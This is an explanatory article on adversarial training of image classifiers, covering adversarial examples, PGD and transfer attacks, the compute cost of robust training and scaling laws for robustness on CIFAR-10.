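# The cost of adversarial training and what transfer attacks show about its limits

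## What are adversarial training and transfer attacks?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for each attacked input. A transfer attack is a way to fool a model without seeing inside it. The attacker finds an altered input that fools a different model, then tries that input on the target model. Researchers developed both ideas mainly on image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "truck" or "stop sign", and most of the evidence still comes from them.

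### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled as a panda. They moved every pixel value up or down by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon.

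An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also showed how little such changes resemble ordinary noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although the changes to those were less than a tenth as large. The weakness is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004.

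Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts each value by ε in the direction that raises the sum raises it by ε × m × n. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the output, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

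### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. For images, the threat model most commonly lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, no value can change by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. (Papers call this cap on the largest single change an ℓ∞ limit, while an ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change.) A sticker on a stop sign may well fool a classifier, but it changes a few pixels by much more than this budget allows, so a model's score at 8/255 gives no direct evidence about stickers.

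Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change that the threat model allows. Researchers can't try every allowed change, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might have fooled the model on some of those too, so the measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

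The usual test of robustness is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

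RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its default test and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. The 98 models on that track averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, well below the most robust model.

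Some of the gap in clean accuracy reflects older or smaller network designs. To account for this, Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and the average gap on CIFAR-10 shrank from about 12 points to 7.6. More than half of the matches were approximate, but the exact matches alone gave a similar average of 7.9 points. Adversarial training thus lowers clean accuracy, in addition to requiring more computation.

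### The objective and the recipe

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make a model's average error on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average error small after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

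Here x is an image and y is its correct label. The change δ has one number for each pixel value, and the condition under "max" keeps each number between −ε and ε. The model is f, with weights θ. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. E is the average over all pairs of images and labels.

The formula's inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to an image that most increases the current model's loss, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that even these worst cases produce a small loss. If a developer could solve the problem perfectly and drive the loss close to zero, no attack within the budget would work. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the budget.

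No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Because it computes one gradient and takes one step, it made adversarial training practical for the first time. Szegedy and colleagues had relied on a much slower search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

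A single large step works best if the loss rises in a straight line, and often it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which after each step moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed taking several small steps in this way, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it worked better than FGSM.

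The standard recipe for adversarial training comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They traced its min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on it began in 1939, and cited two groups that had applied a version of it to neural networks in 2015, though only with single-step attacks. They added a multi-step attack inside the training loop and evidence that this was good enough.

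In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack starts each image in a batch from a random point within the budget of 8, then takes seven PGD steps of size 2 against the current model. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, as in ordinary training. Because each update changes the model, the attack has to start afresh for every batch, and each of its steps requires another gradient.

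Mądry and colleagues tested whether seven steps of PGD come close to finding the worst-case change to an image by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in many different places but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that a rare, much worse change could still exist that gradients fail to find. Later results suggest that PGD was not far from the worst case. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a version of the network and measured an accuracy of 44.04%.

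### White-box, query-based and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient of the loss, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the target's own weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial system, but NIST studies white-box attacks anyway because they test a system against the worst-case adversary.

A black-box attack doesn't require access to the model's weights. One kind, the query-based attack, sends the target many slightly different inputs and learns from the replies. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. Sending many queries may cost money or attract attention, although NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

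The other kind is the transfer attack. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate, meaning a model that does roughly the same job as the target. The attacker can download one, train one on similar data, or train one to imitate the target's answers.
2. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on the surrogate. The attacker has its weights, so this is straightforward.
3. Submit the resulting adversarial example to the target.

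Adversarial examples made for one network don't always fool another. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest: between networks of the same design trained on different data, between different designs for the same task, and between networks for different tasks.

Papers do not all divide by the same number when they calculate success rates for transfer attacks, so the rates need some care to interpret. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists the "fooling rate" as the most popular measure. This is the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the target, out of those that fooled the surrogate. If an attacker alters 100 images, 80 fool the surrogate, and 40 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, but the attack succeeded on 40% of all the images.

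Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer in the same 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. They built adversarial images of digits for one network and tested them on others, including networks trained on separate data. Some of the images fooled the other networks too, but they often failed to transfer. With two networks that were similar except in size, examples built for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples built for the smaller one fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of greater size fooled neither network.

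Transfer attacks became a practical concern in 2016. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reported the first such attack on a remotely hosted network whose weights and design the attackers could not see. They had uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier and returned only labels. To build a surrogate, they drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and had the service label them. They trained a small network on these labels, nudged each image in the direction that most affected that network's output, and had the service label the new images. Each round doubled the collection, and after six rounds they had 6,400 images.

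The surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but the MetaMind network still misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples built on it. That rate rose to 84.24% with a surrogate that started from 150 real MNIST images. Papernot and colleagues then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, with success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports the same two rates with labels queried for only 800 inputs.

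Those figures are high partly because the conditions were easy. The budget against MetaMind was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 that is usual for colour photographs, although people can still read a digit after a change of that size. The targets were also models that Papernot and colleagues had created through their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes this about the Google target, which came from a service for customers to train models on their own data rather than from Google's ready-made image classifier. The experiments still showed that hiding a model's weights is not enough to protect it.

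Adversarial training makes the attacker's job harder. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD from three different sources. When the attack used the network's own gradients (a white-box attack), accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. When it came from a second network trained separately by the same recipe, accuracy fell to 64.2%. When it came from an ordinary network, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. Transferred images sometimes fooled the adversarially trained network, but far less often than the white-box attack did. The remaining questions are how much computation it takes to solve the inner maximisation throughout training, and what a successful transfer attack shows about a model trained this way.

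## Why does each step of adversarial training cost so much more?

Almost all of the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner maximisation, because each step of the attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

### Counting the work in one update

An ordinary training update has three parts that take roughly equal amounts of computation. In the forward pass, the network computes a prediction from the image. The training program then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, computing how the loss depends on each layer's output. At each layer, it also computes how the loss depends on that layer's weights. If each part takes one unit of computation, an ordinary update takes 3 units.

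An attack step needs the forward pass and the gradient through the layers, followed all the way back to the pixels. It doesn't change the weights, so it can skip their gradient and costs only 2 units. Ten attack steps cost 20 units, and the update on the finished adversarial examples costs another 3. The total is 23 units, or 7.7 times the cost of an ordinary update. For an attack with K steps, the general formula is:

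$$\frac{\text{cost of an adversarial update}}{\text{cost of an ordinary update}} = \frac{2K+3}{3}$$

Researchers often make a rougher estimate by multiplying the ordinary training time by the number of attack steps, as *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) does. This gives a factor of 10 instead of 7.7 for ten steps, and 30 instead of 21 for thirty. The estimate is more accurate for code that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and throws them away. Each attack step then takes 3 units, and ten-step training takes 11 times as much compute as ordinary training.

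The choice of loss also matters. A popular alternative to the standard recipe is TRADES, which comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, computed here on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's class probabilities differ between the unaltered and attacked images. The first term encourages accuracy on unaltered images, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. β sets the balance between them.

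TRADES needs extra passes on the unaltered images. The attack is designed to move the model's prediction as far as possible from its prediction on the unaltered image, so the program has to compute that prediction first. This brings a ten-step attack to 21 units. The loss then needs a forward pass on both versions of the image (2 units) and a full backward pass on both (4 units). The whole update takes 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary update.

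Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set out this count for their own CIFAR-10 training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also counted the arithmetic operations with software and got the same 27. They note that more efficient code could save one unit by reusing the first clean prediction.

### Measured training times

Actual training times are fairly close to these counts. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) compares training two common image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without a ten-step attack, using two NVIDIA V100 GPUs and 155 epochs, or passes through the training data. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) makes a similar comparison with seven steps, and also uses Restricted ImageNet, a set of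 about 258,000 larger photographs. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) times single epochs on MNIST.

| Measured by | Network and data | Attack steps | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Measured ratio | Ratio by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 6.2 | 7.7 |
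| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1.2 hours | 9.1 hours | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | ResNet-50, Restricted ImageNet | 7 | 17.7 hours | 127.5 hours (estimate) | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | 10 | 5.4 seconds per epoch | 32.3 seconds per epoch | 6.0 | 7.7 |

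The ten-step ratios are all somewhat below 7.7. Johnson and Rim found that an epoch with K attack steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each step added about half the time of an ordinary epoch, rather than the two-thirds expected from the count. An ordinary epoch probably includes some fixed work, such as loading the images, that the attack steps don't repeat.

Other measured times are higher than the count predicts. Goodwin and colleagues' runs took about seven times as long as ordinary training, rather than 5.7 times. The team also attacked the validation images every five epochs, but that explains only a small part of the excess. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites an earlier measurement for a larger WideResNet, in which adversarial training took 45.22 hours and ordinary training 3.88, a ratio of nearly 12. The count is a good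 guide to the minimum work, but the time also depends on the code and the hardware.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty training methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 with PGD took 6,954 seconds, just under two hours, while training with single-step FGSM took 1,996 seconds. Peak memory was about the same, at 1.30 and 1.39 gigabytes, because the attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory.

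### Why the attack can't run in parallel or in advance

The steps of an attack have to run in sequence because each one needs the gradient at the point the previous step reached. A developer with ten GPUs therefore can't run a ten-step attack by giving each GPU one step to compute at the same time.

A developer can shorten training by dividing the images among several GPUs. When Goodwin and colleagues went from two GPUs to eight, the time for their seven-step CIFAR-10 run fell from 9.1 hours to 3.0, but the total GPU time rose from about 18 hours to 24.

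Attacking the training images once and storing the results would also take much less computation, but the stored examples become less effective as training changes the weights. Gupta and colleagues tested a fully trained WideResNet on adversarial examples made for its own earlier versions. The final model classified examples from the first epochs about as well as unaltered images. Examples made after the learning rate dropped, when the weights changed little, were much more effective.

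Old examples can still be useful as starting points. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries the change made to each image over from one epoch to the next and continues the attack from there. Training programs usually crop and flip the images at random in every epoch, so the method adjusts the stored changes to match. This gave about 6% higher accuracy than reusing them directly.

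### Early runs on ImageNet

These multiples were a much bigger obstacle on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, were the first to try adversarial training at this size. They used 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time, for around 150,000 updates. They attacked only half of the images in each batch, with a single step, which by the count above adds about a third to the computation for each update. They also tried multi-step attacks, but found that these required a lot of computation and saw no benefit.

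Two years later, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* ran the first PGD training on ImageNet, with 50 workers computing gradients and three in reserve. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) then trained against a 30-step attack on 128 V100 GPUs. Training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for the deeper ResNet-152, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports 94 hours on 128 V100s for a ResNet-152, or about 12,000 GPU-hours. Its method ran an additional ten-step attack to choose a separate perturbation budget for each image.

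*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) described clusters of this kind as far beyond the reach of most organisations. Even on CIFAR-10, it put seven-step training of a WideResNet at about four days on one Titan X, a then-current GPU. Newer GPUs have cut the hours considerably, but they also speed up ordinary training, so the ratio between the two training times remains.

### The cost of tuning and testing

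The figures so far are for one training run with settings already chosen. Finding those settings takes more runs, each of them adversarial. With a ten-step attack, a search over 20 combinations of settings takes about as much compute as 150 ordinary runs. Bartoldson and colleagues searched over batch sizes and learning rates before their main experiments. Their whole study of how robustness grows with scale took 238 training runs.

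*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that adversarially trained models can overfit, so a common practice is to measure accuracy under PGD on held-out images during training and stop when it no longer improves. Each check adds computation because it requires running an attack. Tuning can also cancel out the computation saved by a faster method. *SORA* (2026) notes that some single-step methods come close to its robustness only after a separate tuning search for each dataset and network, which typically takes much more computation.

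The trained model must then be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Xie and colleagues' best ImageNet model classified 55.7% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack but only 42.6% under 2,000 steps, so a short test would have overstated its robustness by 13 percentage points. The usual recommendation is at least 1,000 steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) needed 29 million attack steps to test one ImageNet model this way. Training with one attack step per image would use the same number of attack steps in 23 epochs.

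Doldo and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this work. PGD with a fixed step size chooses each move from its current position alone, so if it returns to an earlier position, it will repeat the same loop forever and never fool the model. Their program stops when it detects such a loop, which does not change the measured accuracy. For the ImageNet model, the number of steps fell from 29 million to 2.7 million. Across twelve models, the largest reduction was 96%, but two models had reductions of under 2%.

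They suggest that adversarial training could benefit similarly, but detecting loops would probably help little because training attacks usually stop at about ten steps. Even on the models where attacks reached loops soonest, a typical image that resisted the attack took more than 30 steps to reach one.

A test that takes less compute is often good enough while a project is still under way. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD to compare most of their models, because it takes much less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack's.

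### Savings that keep the multi-step attack

The most drastic ways to reduce the computation are to replace the multi-step attack with a single step or to combine the attack with the weight update, as "free" training does. Several methods instead keep the multi-step attack and try to run it less often or more efficiently.

One way to shorten training is to start attacking later. Since examples made in the first epochs hardly affect the final model, Gupta and colleagues trained on unaltered images until the loss levelled off, then switched to a ten-step attack. This reduced the WideResNet's training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 49.7%, compared with 48.5% when they used attacks from the start. For two smaller networks on CIFAR-10, the method saved 36% and 46% of the time. But when they waited to switch until after the learning rate had dropped, both clean and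 robust accuracy fell.

Another way to reduce the computation is to stop the attack on each image once it has succeeded. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) ends PGD as soon as the current model misclassifies the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) uses a version that allows two more steps after that point. If half of the images need three steps and the rest use all ten, the average is 6.5 steps, and an update takes 16 units instead of 23, which would make training about 1.4 times as fast. The saving shrinks as the model becomes more robust and more images need the full ten steps.

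*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that stopping the attack early in this way can improve clean accuracy while keeping similar accuracy under ten-step PGD. But ten-step PGD is a fairly weak test, and there is reason to expect some loss of accuracy under stronger attacks. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) warn in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* that attacks stopped early may be too weak on hard images, which limits how robust the model can become.

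Ye and colleagues instead attack only a quarter of each batch. They favour images for which the model's score for the correct class is close to its score for another class, since an attack can most easily change how the model classifies these. The model trains on the attacked quarter along with the whole unaltered batch. By the count above, an update should take 8.75 units instead of 23, making training 2.6 times as fast. The measured time on CIFAR-10 fell only from 255.6 minutes to 198.5, a speed-up of 1.3 times, though Ye and colleagues call it nearly a twofold reduction.

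The model kept its robustness in their test, with 40.3% accuracy under 40-step PGD compared with 38.0% for full adversarial training. When they chose the quarter at random, accuracy was only 30.2%, so the selection matters. However, the fully trained model they used for comparison was rather weak. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18, trained with PGD on the same data, reached 46.3% under a 50-step attack.

Attacking fewer images can save very little time. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the fixed overhead of each call to the attack, such as launching programs on the GPU and allocating memory. If the batch is small and the GPU powerful, this overhead takes up most of the time, so removing images from the batch saves almost no time. They tested *BulletTrain* (2021), which attacks mainly the images near the decision boundary, typically 20% to 40% of a batch. On their four-GPU server, it took 173 minutes,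 while attacking every image took 162.

Their own method, AttackRider, uses the idle capacity to attack more images at once. It puts several batches into a single attack, which takes little longer than attacking one. It then shuffles the results, divides them into batches of the original size and updates the model on each in turn. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with six batches attacked together, the times were:

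- For PGD training, 47 minutes instead of 162, a speed-up of 3.4 times. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.8%, against 46.7% before.
- For TRADES, 65 minutes instead of 185, a speed-up of 2.9 times. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.8%, against 48.7% before.

By the sixth update, the examples are five updates out of date, but they evidently still work. Keeping the updates separate was important, though. When Zhan and colleagues made one large update on all six batches, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 42.6%.

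AttackRider helps only when the GPU has spare capacity. On TinyImageNet, where the images have four times as many pixels, only two batches fitted into one attack without extra time, and the speed-up for PGD training fell to 1.5 times. A large WideResNet reached the limit of a single consumer GPU at an eighth of a batch, so the method couldn't speed up its training. Zhan and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for large vision or language models, which take the most compute to train adversarially.

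## Why does robustness also need more data and bigger models?

The extra work in each update, about nine times the ordinary amount with TRADES and a ten-step attack, is only one factor in the total cost. The others are the size of the network and the number of images it trains on, and a robust classifier needs more of both. Bartoldson and colleagues found that one formula gave the compute for all their CIFAR-10 training runs to within 1%:

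$$\text{operations} \approx 7{,}822 \times N \times D$$

An operation is a single addition or multiplication, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of images it processes during training, including repeats. The constant covers 27 units of work per image, each taking roughly 290 operations per weight. The number of operations per weight is that high because a WideResNet applies each weight at many positions in the image. Doubling both N and D therefore quadruples the total number of operations.

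### Robust learning takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness can require more examples even in a very simple artificial problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, centred on a fixed pattern in one class and on its opposite in the other. The pattern's entries are typically of size 1, and random noise with a typical size of around d^(1/4) is added to each.

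A single labelled example is enough to build a classifier that is 99% accurate. The classifier uses that example as its weights. It multiplies each entry of a new input by the matching entry of the example, adds the products, and takes the sign of the total. The noise largely cancels out, while the pattern adds up to about d.

This classifier is easy to attack because small shifts add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. The weights here are mostly noise, so shifting every entry by ε changes the total by about ε × d × d^(1/4), which can easily exceed d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attack then fails roughly when ε × d^(1/4) / √n is less than 1, which means that the number of examples has to satisfy:

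$$n > \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples is enough, up to a constant factor, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier trained on them misclassifies roughly half of the attacked inputs. The proof's attack makes the same change to every input in a class, regardless of the classifier, so in this setting too little data also leaves a model vulnerable to transferred attacks.

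For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. CIFAR-10 doesn't necessarily need 55 times as many images, because photographs don't follow this model and the constants are unknown. The number of examples needed also depends on the type of data. In a second artificial problem, every entry is either +1 or −1. A classifier can round each entry to the nearer value, which erases any small change, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST is close to this case, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and robust accuracy on it reached about 90% early on.

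On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, Schmidt and colleagues trained a WideResNet that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

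Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, and more data doesn't necessarily prevent this. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved for similar artificial problems that extra data can at first widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

### Training longer on the same images makes things worse

A developer who can't get more images might hope to train for longer on the ones available. In ordinary training this usually does little harm. In adversarial training it lowers robust accuracy on new images, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell for most of the remaining training. They found the same pattern on four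 datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These are accuracies under PGD. The "best" column is slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the peak.

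With early stopping, which ends training when robust accuracy peaks, the original PGD recipe had a robust error of 43.2%. The reported figure for TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a clear advance, was 43.4%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new algorithms. They also tried changing the size of the network, penalising large weights and altering the training images in several ways. None of these methods, when trained to the end, did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was a partial exception, as it gave better models at some epochs but erratic results overall.

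More passes over the same 50,000 images therefore soon waste compute. A developer needs new images to make use of a larger training budget.

### Synthetic images and larger networks

The new images don't need human labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a model's robust error into two parts. One depends on whether the model's predictions are correct, and the other on whether they stay the same under attack. Measuring the second part doesn't require labels, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled images.

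Most developers now get the extra images from diffusion models, which generate new pictures that resemble a training set. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million synthetic ones. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with only real images, 73.8% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.6% with only synthetic images. The 90% mixture also raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%.

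Generating the images takes negligible compute compared with adversarial training, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Other developers can also reuse the images.

Larger networks also improve robustness when the training data stay the same. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), each trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. A small ResNet-18 reached 58.50% robust accuracy, a WideResNet with 36 million weights reached 63.38%, and one with 266 million reached 66.10%.

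A theoretical argument also supports using bigger models. A classifier resists small changes more easily if its output varies smoothly with the input. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that, for a broad class of data, fitting the training examples smoothly takes d times as many weights as just fitting them, where d is the number of values in each input. If n weights are enough to fit n examples, a smooth fit needs about n × d. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is close to the size of the best robust models. This may be a coincidence, since the theorem leaves out constant factors. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, a condition on how the data are spread out. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a weaker requirement, under which a number of weights proportional to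 n may be enough.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Theory indicates that robustness needs more data and bigger models, but not how much more or how much bigger. To measure how robustness grows with scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They used ten-step TRADES and showed each image to the network about once, so that every additional image was new. The 238 runs took more than 10²² operations in total.

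They also varied the quality of the images by using seven versions of their image generators. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between synthetic and real images. It is zero for a perfect match, and their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. Their main scaling law predicts the model's loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

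The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images raise E′ and lower B′, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

Robustness requires so much compute because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both multiplies the compute by about 370.

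Even so, the law was useful at the scales researchers could reach. It indicated that earlier leading models were too large for the number of images they trained on, and that network and dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million weights with the same compute as the previous leading model, a WideResNet of 267 million weights. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger one.

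Their best model had 366 million weights. During training, it processed 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, plus one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations by the compute formula. The model classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

The fitted law comes close to this result. It gives a loss L of 0.695 for that network, that many images and an FID of 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy was about 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives 73.6%. This figure is for accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the model did slightly better than the law implies. Halving both shrinking terms from here would take 370 times the compute and add only about 5 percentage points.

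### The projection of 10³⁰ operations

Bartoldson and colleagues then extended the law far beyond their experiments. They estimated that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. The published constants give these predictions for the best split between network size and data:

| Training compute (operations) | Images as good as the best generator's (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
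|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The headline figure of 10³⁰ operations assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images. With images from the best generator in the study, the accuracy predicted by the law never reaches 90%, however much compute is used. Even with perfect images, under the law, a 10³⁰-operation training run for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes would need a network of about 3 trillion weights and about 45 trillion training images.

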